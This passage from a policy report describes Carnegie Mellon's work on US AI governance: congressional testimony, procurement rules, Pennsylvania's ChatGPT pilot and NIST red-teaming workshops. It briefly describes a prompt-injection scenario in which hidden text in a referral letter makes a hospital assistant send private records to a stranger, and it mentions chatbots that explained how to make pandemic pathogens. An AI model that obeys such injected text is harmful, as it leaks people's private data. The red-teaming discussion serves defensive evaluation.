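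Rob Strayer of the Information Technology Industry Council, the other trade association at the hearing, argued that regulation can't work well until there are specific standards for measuring and evaluating models. He also wanted Congress to look for gaps in existing law before adding to it. Krishnan's plan partly meets the first objection because NIST would write the standards before auditors used them, though writing them could take years.

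General-purpose models are a bigger gap in the plan, because whether a report is required depends on how a system is used. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, might be able to help design a weapon but require no report until someone used it to build a hiring tool.

In July 2024 Hickenlooper and Senator Shelley Moore Capito introduced a bill directing NIST to write voluntary guidelines for independent AI audits. This is probably the bill most likely to have been influenced by Krishnan's testimony, since Hickenlooper had chaired the hearing. But many people were recommending audits by then, and Krishnan had asked for mandatory measures. The bill did not pass in that Congress either.

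### An emergency team for AI

Krishnan's last proposal had a precedent at Carnegie Mellon. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disrupted much of the early internet. The government responded by founding the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at the university, where it is now a division of the Software Engineering Institute. Two months before the hearing, Krishnan and Martial Hebert, dean of the School of Computer Science, called for an AI version of CERT in an op-ed, *Back to the future* (Krishnan and Hebert, 2023).

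The team would connect the companies that make AI systems with the organizations and people who use them. It would catalog incidents, test models, recommend fixes and share what it learned. For example, a hospital might discover that hidden text in a referral letter makes its AI assistant send private records to a stranger. The hospital would report this, and the team would reproduce the failure. The team might then find the same weakness at several banks using the same model, which otherwise might not have learned of it until a thief exploited it. The team would tell the developer, check the repair and then publish advice.

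Krishnan also gave the team a national security role, in which it would respond quickly to threats such as chemical and biological weapons and combine public, restricted and classified work. He cited a 2023 paper by Soice and colleagues about an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in which students without scientific training spent an hour questioning chatbots. The chatbots suggested four pathogens that could cause a pandemic and explained how to make them from synthetic DNA.

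None of Krishnan's other proposals addressed harm on this scale. A catalog of past incidents would do little against a biological weapon, because the first incident could kill a great many people. Testing models for dangerous abilities beforehand would help far more. Krishnan included testing in the team's tasks but did not propose giving the team power to delay a model that failed.

He wanted Congress to set the team up quickly through federally funded research centers, nonprofits that work mainly for the government. In his spoken remarks he named two of these centers, the Software Engineering Institute and MITRE. Carnegie Mellon runs the institute, so the university stood to gain money and influence if Congress took its dean's advice. But the institute's decades of experience with CERT are a good reason to choose it.

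The comparison with computer security has limits. A software company can often repair a flaw by changing a few lines of code, but AI developers usually can't find one place in a model that causes a bad answer. They retrain the model or add a filter instead, and a slightly different request may still produce a bad answer. As the op-ed describes it, the team would also award a voluntary seal of approval, so it could end up investigating failures in products it had certified.

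Specialists still disagree about how much of the older approach carries over. NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), the program for a meeting on AI incidents, includes a talk by Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services, who regards AI incident response as the usual planning cycle applied to new assets. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity thinks AI agents break each stage of that cycle at a particular point. For instance, a company can contain an ordinary attack by cutting off part of its network, but containing an AI agent requires restricting the agent's permissions.

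Congress did not create the team Krishnan proposed, and several organizations now do parts of its job. The Software Engineering Institute set up an AI Security Incident Response Team. It grew out of concerns the institute's researchers had in the summer of 2023, about when the op-ed appeared, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* (2024). CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, held its first AI incident response exercise in June 2024. AI companies share threat information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed a center for sharing information on AI security threats, led by the Department of Homeland Security.

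Violet Turri of the Software Engineering Institute was still recommending a federal incident database at the 2026 NIST meeting. Turri's team had found that existing records often lack details about the AI system involved and rely on second-hand accounts. The team wants mandatory disclosure and a confidential way to submit reports. Krishnan had not asked for mandatory disclosure, and without it companies have an obvious reason to keep embarrassing failures to themselves.

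### Memos, briefings and a military council

Much of Krishnan's testimony developed ideas from *Toward AI Accountability*, a Block Center memo that he and 13 colleagues, several from the Responsible AI initiative, had published in January 2023. They argued that existing law mostly dealt with harm after it happened. They also described a "many hands" problem, in which the people who buy a system, prepare its data and build its model can each blame the others for a bad decision. Their remedies included impact assessments before deployment, mandatory audits above a set level of risk, a larger role for the people a system affects, and more technical staff at the agencies that would enforce the rules.

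One of their suggestions, to limit liability to harms from a system's intended use as its developer defines it, could have weakened accountability. A company that sold a chatbot for office work could then argue that it was not liable if a customer used it to plan an attack. The Block Center later changed its position and recommended dividing liability according to how much control the developer, the deploying organization and the user each had.

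The university's experts also gave many private briefings. Carnegie Mellon's *CMU's Summer of AI Experts on the Hill* lists 2023 briefings for groups including the National Security Council, the FBI, the Justice Department and the AI caucuses of both houses of Congress. That September, Ghani testified to another Senate committee, and he, Krishnan, Heidari and Mitchell took part in policy roundtables, according to the university's *CMU Artificial Intelligence Experts Brief Policymakers*. One of the members of Congress who welcomed them was a graduate of the university. The briefings show that officials were willing to listen, but the university doesn't report what its experts recommended in each meeting, so outsiders can't check whether anyone acted on their advice.

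Even less is public about Krishnan's work with the military. According to RegHorizon's conference biography, *Ramayya Krishnan*, he became chair of the Defense Department's Responsible AI Academic Council in 2023. CDAO, the department's digital and AI office, has described plans for an academic consortium to encourage research on responsible AI and introduce students to military problems. It did not name the council, so the two may not be the same body. No record of the council's members, meetings or advice is readily available.

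### What reached the page

In May 2024 the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, the four senators who had held the AI Insight Forums, published a roadmap for AI legislation. It covers all of Krishnan's subjects, usually in much weaker terms.

| Krishnan's request, 2023 | Closest item in the senators' roadmap, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Agencies must use the NIST framework | Test AI systems appropriately when agencies buy them |
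| Mandatory labels and detection tools | Consider incentives for companies to provide provenance information |
| Audited records of training data | Evaluate whether transparency requirements are needed |
| Validation report before high-stakes use | Place case-by-case requirements on high-risk uses if necessary, and support auditing standards |
| National response team | Explore whether an AI information-sharing center is needed |

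Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Experts Lent Expertise to New U.S. Artificial Intelligence 'Roadmap'* quotes the university's vice president for research as pleased to see the faculty's expertise "reflected in these recommendations". The article's most concrete evidence is that the roadmap includes Forlizzi's statement to one of the senators' forums. But the senators listed all of the more than 150 participants and linked to their written statements in an appendix, and they did not credit Krishnan or Forlizzi with any recommendation. The roadmap also only made suggestions to committees. *Opening Statement of Chairman Jay Obernolte*, from January 2026, was still urging Congress to enact a federal framework for AI.

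Krishnan's testimony repeats word for word a recommendation in the accountability memo about stating a system's intended uses and measuring its reliability. This is the only passage that can be traced verbatim from one text to another, and both texts came from Carnegie Mellon.

The Block Center tried again when the presidency changed hands in 2025. The Block Center's *The United States Government's Role in Harnessing Technology for Future Prosperity*, a memo for the incoming administration and Congress, has recommendations in six areas:

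- **Science:** more computing power for researchers, shared collections of experimental data, and automated laboratories that scientists can use over the internet.
- **Safe and responsible AI:** mandatory evaluation for high-risk uses, ratings from existing agencies, and logs that auditors can inspect.
- **Health care:** secure data sharing between institutions, and AI tools designed for places with few resources.
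- **Education:** gradual trials, stronger privacy for students, and AI that assists teachers without replacing them.
- **Energy:** standard reporting of data centers' emissions, a modernized grid and support for nuclear power.
- **Work:** a "GI Bill" to pay for retraining, more apprenticeships, and better data on AI's effects on jobs.

Krishnan contributed to the memo, but it omits both the response team and mandatory watermarks. The center may have left them out because it expected the new administration to dislike regulation, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the memo still recommends mandatory evaluations. It also recommends research on testing AI, especially frontier systems. It cites Hendrycks and colleagues' *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, but only on propaganda and on companies' difficulty in balancing safety with profit.

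The memo's contributors cited a 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, as evidence that AI speeds up research and makes workers more productive. The paper was about scientists at a materials company. In May 2025, after the memo was written, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data. The contributors had no obvious way of knowing about the problem, and their recommendations don't depend on that paper alone.

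Several of the memo's ideas resemble items in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, including automated laboratories, scientific datasets and research on AI and jobs. These proposals were popular, and the White House received more than 10,000 public comments while preparing the plan, so they may have come from other sources. The memo may itself have drawn on the 2023 hearing. Its "GI Bill" for AI echoes Cantwell, who said there, with Krishnan at the witness table, that workers needed something "as grand as the GI Bill".

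Later congressional testimony from the units is harder to find. A search under Krishnan's name found none from 2025 or 2026, though colleagues may have testified more often. Michael D. Smith, a professor at Heinz College, testified in July 2025 before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee investigating AI companies' use of copyrighted works as training data.

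## How governments buy and use AI

Governments can also influence AI by refusing to buy systems that don't meet their terms. On September 14, 2023, two days after Krishnan's testimony, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee held a hearing on procurement, the process by which a government specifies, buys and accepts a product or service. One of the five witnesses was Rayid Ghani, a professor of machine learning and public policy who co-leads the Responsible AI initiative.

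### Ghani's case for better contracts

Senator Gary Peters, the committee's chairman, told the hearing that federal agencies had bought more than half of their AI tools from commercial vendors. Ghani (2023) argued in *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement* that agencies therefore have to say what they want when they buy a system. Developers make hundreds of choices that determine how a system behaves. If the agency doesn't tell them which outcomes matter, they decide for themselves, and the public may never learn what they decided.

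*Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2024) records an example Ghani gave under questioning. Some police departments buy software meant to identify officers likely to use unjustified force, so that supervisors can step in early. In their requests for proposals, the departments asked how reliably the system would run and whether people could log in, but not whether it would prevent shootings. A vendor could therefore have met every requirement with software that flagged the wrong officers.

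Ghani wanted agencies to hold vendors to account at each of five steps. For a system that matches unemployed people with training courses, they might look like this:

1. **Set goals.** The agency, its counselors and unemployed people agree on what the system should achieve, such as more people in work without wider gaps between groups.
2. **Turn the goals into technical requirements.** The agency specifies what the system should predict and which errors it should try hardest to avoid.
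3. **Build and document.** The vendor records its design choices, including the data it used, and gives evidence that they serve the goals.
4. **Run a trial.** Before full deployment, the vendor shows that the system achieves the original goals.
5. **Monitor.** The agency keeps checking the results, including what counselors do with the system's advice.

Another witness, Devaki Raj, showed why the last step matters. Raj's company, CrowdAI, had built software that mapped wildfires from drone footage. It worked very well in Northern California's forests, but the company had to retrain it when fires shifted toward urban areas in the south. If the contract had paid only for delivery, the state would have been left with software that performed worse as the fires moved.

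Ghani made four recommendations. Agencies should buy AI for a specific use, never as a general-purpose product. They should share templates that ask every vendor the same basic questions, such as which people the system fails and how it compares with the people who now make the decision. The communities affected should take part from the beginning. Procurement staff need training and tools, partly so that they can avoid long contracts and systems that won't let them export their own data. Ghani estimated that agencies could standardize about 80% of the requirements and would have to write the other 20% for each use.

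He suggested that universities help write the guidelines and train officials until agencies could do more themselves. Carnegie Mellon already ran such training, so it stood to benefit. It would have benefited in a similar way from Krishnan's response team.

Senator James Lankford asked the witnesses for a concise definition of responsible AI and got two rather general answers. Ghani's approach partly avoids the need for a general definition, because an agency buying software for job counselors only has to define good results for job counseling. But it leaves the hard choices to the people who write contracts. William Roberts, who had directed purchasing for the Defense Department's AI center, told the senators that these officials lacked the training to make them. He had also seen plans for responsible use get less attention than whether the product worked.

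Senator Rand Paul doubted that contract terms would protect the public when the two parties couldn't agree on what the First Amendment forbids. He was worried about government censorship, but his objection applies to other values too, because someone with authority has to choose a value before a contract can enforce it.

### Which mistakes are worse

A system that recommends whether to lend money can reject someone who would have repaid or approve someone who won't. Ghani argues that its designers have to decide how bad each mistake is. Loan officers make the same judgment, but usually without writing it down, and each may make it differently.

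The job-training program shows how this works in numbers. Suppose the software estimates the probability, p, that a person will stay unemployed without help. If the program offers training, it risks wasting a place on somebody who would have found work anyway. The expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a "false positive", or needless help. If it offers nothing, the expected cost is p × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a "false negative", or missing a person who needed help. Offering training is the cheaper choice when

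p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

This is a standard result in decision theory. If both mistakes are equally bad, the cutoff is 0.5. If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is 1/6, or about 0.17.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 unemployed people, the software gives 200 a 60% chance of needing help, 300 a 30% chance and 500 a 10% chance. These estimates are right on average. Each place given to someone who doesn't need help costs $3,000.

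| Invented example | Cutoff of 0.5 | Cutoff of 0.17 |
|---|---|---|
| People offered training | 200 | 500 |
| Needed it and got it | 120 | 210 |
| Got it needlessly | 80 | 290 |
| Needed it and missed out | 140 | 50 |
| Cost of mistakes if a miss costs $3,000 | $660,000 | $1,020,000 |
| Cost of mistakes if a miss costs $15,000 | $2,340,000 | $1,620,000 |

Both columns use the same software, with the same accuracy. The better cutoff depends entirely on how much harm a miss does, and judging that harm means deciding what the state owes people who lose their jobs. A vendor who leaves the cutoff at 0.5, perhaps because it looks neutral, makes that decision, and the agency may not know that anyone made it. In this example, 90 people who needed training don't get it as a result.

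A lower cutoff isn't always better, because false positives can be the more harmful mistake. Raj's company built a model to find remote airstrips used by drug traffickers. It found every one, but it also flagged so many dirt roads that it was of little use to the analysts, who had to check each result.

Real programs face problems that the formula leaves out. If the state can pay for only 300 places, its budget sets the cutoff, and the question becomes whether to fund more. If the software underestimates need among people with irregular work histories, they lose out even though everyone faces the same cutoff. Someone who is very likely to stay unemployed also may not benefit from this particular course. Ghani warned that a system built only for efficiency could leave behind the people who are hardest or most expensive to help, a real danger when officials judge a program by job placements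 per dollar.

Ghani also wanted agencies to specify how much harm errors do to people of different races, sexes and incomes. That is useful for testing because it would show whether one group bears most of the misses. Using different cutoffs for different groups would be much more contentious. In lending, federal law generally forbids treating applicants differently by race or sex.

### The PREPARED for AI Act

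Peters introduced S. 4495, a bill on federal AI purchasing, in June 2024, with Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, as cosponsor. *Promoting Responsible Evaluation and Procurement to Advance Readiness for Enterprise-Wide Deployment (PREPARED)* (2024), from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, explains what the bill would have done.

The bill set different rules for different uses of AI. Agencies could not use AI to infer emotions from faces or to build a social scoring system. They also could not use it to categorize people by biometric data and act against them on that basis, with a narrow exception for child abuse investigations. For high-risk uses, which affect people's rights or safety, an agency would have to get documentation from the vendor, test the system before deploying it and monitor it afterwards. The contract would have to cover the system's purpose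 and risks, rights to government data, testing and the reporting of harm. A late amendment also called for a report on extremely low-risk uses that agencies could approve faster.

Much of this resembles Ghani's advice. For example, the White House budget office would have written model templates, and agencies would have consulted affected communities where appropriate. But the committee's summary includes no requirement to state which errors are worse or who should decide. The bill also would have let each agency's chief AI officer judge whether a vendor's documentation was good enough, and it would have allowed waivers.

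The committee approved the bill by 8 votes to 3 on July 31, 2024. Republicans cast all three votes against it, and four absent Republicans recorded their opposition. The bill required an AI officer in every agency. Lankford, who voted no, had told the 2023 hearing that such an officer would be like a screwdriver representative whose job was to find more uses for screwdrivers.

The Congressional Budget Office estimated a cost of $86 million over five years. Of this, $77 million was for two pilot programs to help agencies buy new technology, and only $9 million was for writing policies and reports. Testing and monitoring every high-risk government system would probably cost far more than that, so agencies might have written the required documents but done little of the testing and monitoring.

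The bill reached the Senate calendar on December 16, 2024, the last action listed in FastDemocracy's *PREPARED for AI Act*. It died when that Congress ended a few weeks later, so it had little influence on the government. Ghani's influence on the bill is unproven. The committee's report mentions neither him nor the 2023 hearing, and it cites the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, on agencies' dependence on vendors. Peters had also introduced legislation on chief AI officers before Ghani testified.

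### Federal purchasing since 2025

The White House budget office has made most of the rules instead. In April 2025, alongside its order on high-impact uses, it issued a memo telling agencies that buy AI to avoid dependence on a single vendor and to monitor what they buy. The memo also bars vendors from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without the agency's explicit consent. Ghani had warned about some of the same problems, although they are familiar to anyone who buys software for the government.

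That July, President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out. In December, the budget office told agencies how to write these requirements into contracts. Ghani had asked the government to write its values into contracts, with equity as the main example. The Trump administration used the same method for nearly the opposite aim. Contract terms, like the NIST framework, can change with each new president.

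The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, arranged for agencies to get general-purpose AI cheaply. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered agencies a year's access to its chatbot for $1. Microsoft followed with an agreement in September. According to IT Brew's *The federal government keeps making AI partnerships. Now what?* (2026), the GSA expects these tools to help with tasks including back-office work, translation and the analysis of large datasets.

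This is close to what Ghani advised against. An agency can state the purpose of a risk score before buying it, but it can't predict everything thousands of employees will ask a chatbot to do. Most of the control therefore has to come later, from rules about use and managers who enforce them. An agency that builds its work around a $1 product may also find it hard to stop using it when the price goes up.

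### How seven cities buy AI

Cheap software had already weakened controls in city governments. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024 for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*. Heidari was one of the researchers, and the Block Center's seed fund helped pay for the study. Five of the cities could not develop their own AI.

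In a formal purchase, a city publishes a request for proposals, scores the vendors' answers and negotiates a contract. Ghani's templates would fit easily into this process, but the study found that most AI enters city government by other routes. Employees can often buy tools below a certain price with a government card, or sign up for free ones, without telling the IT department. Cities accept donated software and "piggyback" on contracts that other governments have negotiated. Vendors also add AI to products a city already uses.

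One procurement director explained that cities set price limits as a rough guide to risk. Those limits work for office furniture, but no price limit would have caught the free transcription tool that an employee used in another city. The tool could have passed residents' information to the vendor.

The researchers didn't count purchases, so their finding that cities acquire most AI outside formal purchasing relies on employees' accounts. They found the cities through professional contacts, and the sample leaned toward large ones. They also interviewed no vendors. Small towns probably have weaker controls because they have fewer specialists.

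Formal purchases had problems too. Vendors refused to say how accurate their systems were for different demographic groups or whether they would train models on the city's data, often calling the information proprietary. Some cities got figures but couldn't interpret them. A privacy specialist whose department asked vendors for a standard measure of accuracy could not tell what value was good enough. Another city, struggling to reach its vendor, discovered that its contract included only five support phone calls.

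Ghani's fourth step, the trial, is hard to carry out because cities usually had to sign a contract before they could use the system. Several employees regretted terms they had agreed to before the harm appeared. A short trial contract that the city can leave would help, and Roberts had told the senators that the government needs to be able to pull out of projects that aren't working.

Some cities did better because their reviewers could reject purchases. One city's policy required an AI review, and its IT director refused to buy from a vendor that wouldn't share basic performance figures. Elsewhere, reviewers could only advise, and colleagues went ahead with vendors that had failed to meet the city's standards. Three of the seven cities had set up separate AI reviews, which can cover free tools as well as expensive ones.

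Johnson and colleagues also sent the cities educational material, and report that their conversations with the cities often prompted them to join networks for sharing advice, revise their purchasing or even adopt new AI policies. If they are right, this is some of the most direct influence any of Carnegie Mellon's policy units has had, but the cities are anonymous, so nobody outside the project can check the claim.

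### Pennsylvania's dashboard and its AI order

The Block Center has advised Pennsylvania's government more closely than any other. In April 2020, Carnegie Mellon built a dashboard to help Governor Tom Wolf's administration decide how to reopen businesses during the pandemic. According to TribLive, a team of 30 faculty, students and researchers worked on it, using data from five state departments. For each region and industry, the dashboard weighed the risk to workers, the spread of the virus, hospital capacity, and the effects on the economy and supply chains.

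Reopening too early and staying closed too long both do harm, and data can't settle how many lost jobs are worth one avoided outbreak. According to the Block Center, Krishnan said the tool was meant to inform the governor's team. Guza (2020) reported in *Gov. Wolf* that Wolf called the state's criteria "not a hard and fast rule" and expected to make some subjective decisions. In a notice posted by Delaware Township, the state also said that no single tool or model could determine when to reopen. None of these accounts identifies a county or industry that reopened on a different date because of the dashboard.

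In September 2023, Wolf's successor, Josh Shapiro, signed an executive order at Carnegie Mellon on generative AI. It tells agencies to weigh ten values, including accuracy, privacy, equity, innovation and employee empowerment, when they design, buy or use such systems. The passage that the state later published with its pilot results doesn't rank these values, so an agency still has to decide what to do when, say, a more accurate system requires more private data. The order also created a governing board, which the Block Center advises. Penn State's center for applied AI also advises the board, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania.

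The Block Center ran workshops for the board on the basics of AI, privacy and security, and governing AI through procurement. Its staff also met monthly with the state's director of emerging technologies, according to Carnegie Mellon University. The procurement workshop could have introduced state officials to Ghani's ideas, but the university does not name the speakers or identify any purchasing rule that the state changed afterwards.

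Six graduate students at Heinz College compared Pennsylvania's goals and procedures for generative AI with those of neighboring states. They also built a tool to help state employees define a problem and choose a suitable kind of AI for it, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Shapiro Unveils AI Pilot Program Results at Carnegie Mellon*. Ghani had recommended this kind of early planning to the Senate. The Block Center later proposed trying a broader toolkit on two or three of the state's problems, which would give better evidence of whether such tools help.

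### The ChatGPT pilot

In January 2024 Pennsylvania announced that it would test ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version of OpenAI's chatbot, with state employees. The Block Center advised on the pilot. Over about a year, 175 people in 14 agencies used it, and licenses, training and support cost $108,000, according to Hakas (2025) in *More Pa. government agencies are turning to AI. Critics say that’s risky*.

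*Lessons from Pennsylvania’s Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (Commonwealth of Pennsylvania, 2025), the state's own report, describes the participants as volunteers, mostly aged 35 to 54 and with postgraduate degrees. Officials handpicked the first group from the Office of Administration, which runs the state's IT and personnel services. Of the 136 people who gave feedback, 56 began in the spring of 2024 and 80 joined from August. They filled in a survey every two weeks for about two months and another at the end, and could attend weekly focus groups.

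More than 85% of participants called the experience positive. In the final survey, participants estimated that they used ChatGPT for 35 minutes a day and that it saved them 95 minutes a day. Shapiro announced the 95-minute figure at Carnegie Mellon in March 2025, and the state and the university have repeated it often.

The 95-minute figure is weak evidence of how much time the state saved. Nobody timed the work or compared it with that of similar employees without ChatGPT. In one release, the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania says the 95 minutes apply to days when people used the tool, and nearly half of participants used it only occasionally. An employee who used it one day a week would save an average of 19 minutes a working day. People who had dropped out may also have ignored the final survey. The NC Department of State Treasurer's *Lessons from NC Treasurer’s Office Generative AI Pilot with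 ChatGPT* (2025) reports savings of 30 to 60 minutes or more a day in a similar pilot, but that pilot also relied on surveys.

Pennsylvania could have gathered much better evidence for little extra money. It didn't have room for all the volunteers at once, so some waited for months. If officials had chosen the first group by lottery and given the same tasks that spring to that group and to those still waiting, they could have measured the difference in speed and quality. Some Block Center faculty know how to run such an experiment, but it's unclear from the published accounts whether anyone suggested one.

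The pilot cost about $617 per participant. If an hour of an employee's time costs the state $50, each participant had to save only about 12 hours over the whole pilot to cover that, not counting staff time spent on training and surveys. The exact figure for time saved therefore hardly matters to the purchase, but it would matter a great deal if the state used it to decide how many people to employ.

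Pennsylvania's IT contracts had required vendors to comply with 93 policies totaling more than 500 pages, and employees used ChatGPT to help consolidate them into 34. That probably did more for procurement than faster emails would. But one participant who tried the chatbot for legal research found that it kept citing cases that didn't exist or didn't contain the law in question. Writing and summarizing were among the most popular uses and also among the most often disappointing.

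Cole Gessner of the Block Center told Hakas to treat generative AI like a summer intern whose work needs checking. State policy requires employees to check its work, and forbids them to leave decisions to it or enter private data. The advice is sound for a draft letter, which an employee can read in a minute, but it helps less with a summary of 500 pages, because checking the summary properly means reading most of those pages.

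### From drafting emails to handling benefits

Later in 2025, Pennsylvania signed an agreement with Carnegie Mellon for advice on AI, covering policy, risk assessments and governance (Fox-Sowell, *Pennsylvania taps Carnegie Mellon University for AI advisory services*). The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Expands Artificial Intelligence Collaboration with Carnegie Mellon University* gives no price. The agreement is good evidence that officials valued the university's earlier help, though the state also signed a similar one with the University of Pennsylvania that October (Mott, 2025, *University of Pennsylvania and Commonwealth of Pennsylvania Sign a Cooperative AI Advising*).

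By about March 2026, more than 3,000 Pennsylvania state employees in 35 agencies were using generative AI, according to the state's *Shapiro Administration Expands Safe and Responsible AI Across State Government*. That is roughly 4% of the workforce. Employees must first take a course on responsible use from InnovateUS, a training organization for public employees. Since March 2025, a group of managers and members of the caseworkers' union, SEIU Local 668, has met regularly to discuss how the Department of Human Services uses AI.

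The state has also begun to use AI on documents and questions from the public, where mistakes matter more. Since October 2025 the Department of Human Services has used software to check the documents people upload and warn them if a page looks blurry or irrelevant. The software scanned nearly 400,000 documents and flagged about 30% of them. A needless warning takes an applicant a few minutes to deal with and may cause some worry, but a missed problem can delay benefits by much longer, so it makes sense to warn people fairly readily. The state doesn't report how many warnings were wrong, so nobody can tell whether the software strikes the right balance between needless warnings and missed problems.

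The chatbot for unemployment benefits has tighter limits. Since June 2025 it has used AI to match each question to an answer that staff have already approved, and it passes anything else to a person. This means it can't invent a rule, though it can still pick the wrong answer. The state says the number of customers the chatbot helps from start to finish, without a person, has risen by about 65%. Some of them may have received the wrong answer or given up, so the figure has the same weakness as the uptime requirements in Ghani's police example. A better measure would be how many people received the benefits they were entitled to, and how soon.

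The state credits Carnegie Mellon with general advice and doesn't mention the university helping to build or test these two systems. Local agencies in Pennsylvania are buying AI too, and in 2025 most local governments had no specific rules for it, Hakas reported. Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, was still writing its policy. That June, Pittsburgh's housing authority approved about $160,000 for a one-year trial of software to process recertifications, the regular checks on whether tenants still qualify for housing aid. The authority has around 5,100 tenants, most of whom recertify every two years, so the software would cost roughly $60 per case. The authority expected it to cut processing times by up to half and the backlog by up to three-quarters. Those targets measure speed, but the worst mistake for a tenant would be wrongly losing aid.

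## Testing AI systems with the federal standards agency

Only testing can show how often software like the housing authority's would wrongly cut off a tenant, and in 2023 experts agreed on little about how to test it. NIST's Risk Management Framework leaves the choice of measurements to each organization. Carnegie Mellon's policy researchers began working with NIST on this problem by examining systems that local governments and businesses already used. Three years later, Krishnan and two colleagues proposed a national network of cybersecurity testing sites as AI agents, systems that act on their own over many steps, become common.

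### Too few beds

In July 2023 the Block Center and NIST held a two-day workshop at the university on putting the framework into practice. People from local government, nonprofits, banking, health care and labor described how they used AI or hoped to, and researchers looked for ways to help. The Block Center's *Operationalizing the NIST AI RMF Framework*, a white paper from that November, summarizes several cases. In one, a city used software to decide which roads to repair first. Employees noticed that it tended to favor the wealthiest neighborhoods, but the developers wouldn't share their code.

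In Allegheny County's case, the human services department had 800 beds for close to 1,000 homeless people, so it had to decide who would go without. An older model relied on what people said about themselves, and staff struggled with the outdated data system behind it. In 2020 the county began a new approach that used more data, kept staff involved in decisions and brought in outside reviewers to check for unfairness. The Block Center offers those reviews as an example of the framework's "govern" function. It doesn't report what the reviewers found, so the case is evidence of a sensible process but provides little evidence about whether the tool ranks people well.

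All the cases in the white paper concern present harms, as did the seed grants the Block Center later offered for ideas from the workshop. Heidari said the projects would address risks such as bias, loss of privacy and lack of transparency, according to Carnegie Mellon University.

### Is red teaming "security theater"?

President Biden's executive order that October told NIST to write guidelines by July 26, 2024, for red teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or behave harmfully. The order addressed misuse and dangerous abilities as well as discrimination. In February 2024 the Block Center and the K&L Gates Initiative held a one-day workshop to help NIST with the guidelines, with speakers from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the AI company Hugging Face.

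Heidari doubted that everyone who recommended red teaming meant the same thing by it. For *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), Heidari's group had surveyed the research literature and compared public accounts of recent exercises in the AI industry. Carnegie Mellon's *Supporting NIST’s Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024) summarizes the group's findings on six of these exercises.

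Most of the exercises tested language models, and their targets were often vague, such as "risks to national security" or harmful behavior in general. Broad targets can make a test look thorough, but Heidari warned that they can also push testers toward whatever is easiest to find. A volunteer with an afternoon to find "anything harmful" will probably find an offensive joke. Checking whether the model gives useful help with a biological weapon takes specialists, who may need days to judge its answers.

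The testers included specialists, members of the public and other language models. Some companies ran one round of tests, while others used the first round to choose targets for the next. Some published examples of what went wrong, and others considered their findings too sensitive to publish. The companies often didn't explain what they had fixed or whether the fix worked.

A company can therefore truthfully say it has red-teamed a model, whether it investigated seriously or only took a quick look. "Security theater" means precautions that make people feel safer without making them much safer. Feffer and colleagues apply the term more narrowly than their paper's subtitle, "Silver Bullet or Security Theater?", might suggest. They think red teaming can be valuable and that companies may do it well in private, but they object to offering it as an answer to every risk.

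Public accounts of six exercises are weak evidence of how good the tests were, because a careful team can write a poor report. They are much better evidence of how much outsiders can learn from such reports, which is what matters to a regulator or a customer.

Heidari proposed questions that a testing team should answer. Before the test, the team should specify the exact version of the system, the kind of attacker it assumes, the weakness it is looking for, who is on the team and what would count as success. During the test, it should record the testers' time, computing power and access to the model, and ask whether a real attacker would have as much. Afterwards, it should say who can see and verify the results and whether anyone will fix the problems. An outsider could use the answers to judge how far to trust a test that found no problems.

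That July, NIST published a generative AI companion to the framework and noted in it that a red team's results depend on its members' background and expertise. Workshop participants had reached the same conclusion, but so had many of NIST's other advisers.

Reporting has improved since then, at least in published guidance. In 2026 guidance on outside evaluations, OpenAI recommended that if a model still improves with a larger testing budget, evaluators should report its score as the result for that budget and test setup, not as the limit of what the model can do. This is close to Heidari's question about resources. Outsiders have also started checking companies' safeguards in public. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from July 2026, the research organization FAR.AI presents a measure of safeguard strength that doesn't rely on the companies' own claims.

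The workshop's advice to test whole systems has had less effect. A company might put the same language model into a chatbot that answers questions about housing aid and into software that reads applicants' files, and the two could fail in different ways. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) still finds that a large share of evaluation research has focused on models, although people mostly encounter the applications built on them.

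### Four phases for one housing tool

In September 2024, NIST awarded Carnegie Mellon $6 million for longer-term work on testing entire AI systems. According to the university, AIMSEC was to develop tools, metrics and procedures for this testing and try them out in fields such as human services, education, finance and energy.

AIMSEC's *Our Approach* divides an evaluation into four phases: scoping, testing the model on existing data, red teaming and field testing. The center also wants to "shift left", or start testing earlier in development. Developers would then collect evidence as they build, instead of handing a finished product to a tester who has to work out how it was made.

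A tool like Allegheny County's shows what each phase contributes. Suppose a county has 800 beds for 1,000 homeless people and wants software to rank the people by how badly they would fare without a bed. Apart from the bed count and the approximate number of people, the details are invented.

In scoping, the county first decides what "badly" means. It could rank people by risk of dying, risk of going to the hospital or time already spent homeless, and each would produce a different list. Caseworkers, people who have been homeless and data specialists need to agree on one measure and check which records could support it. This produces a written goal to test the tool against in later phases. If they choose the wrong goal, the tool could pass every later test and still send beds to the wrong people. For instance, a ranking based on hospital stays, which are easy to count, could miss people who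 are just as ill but avoid hospitals.

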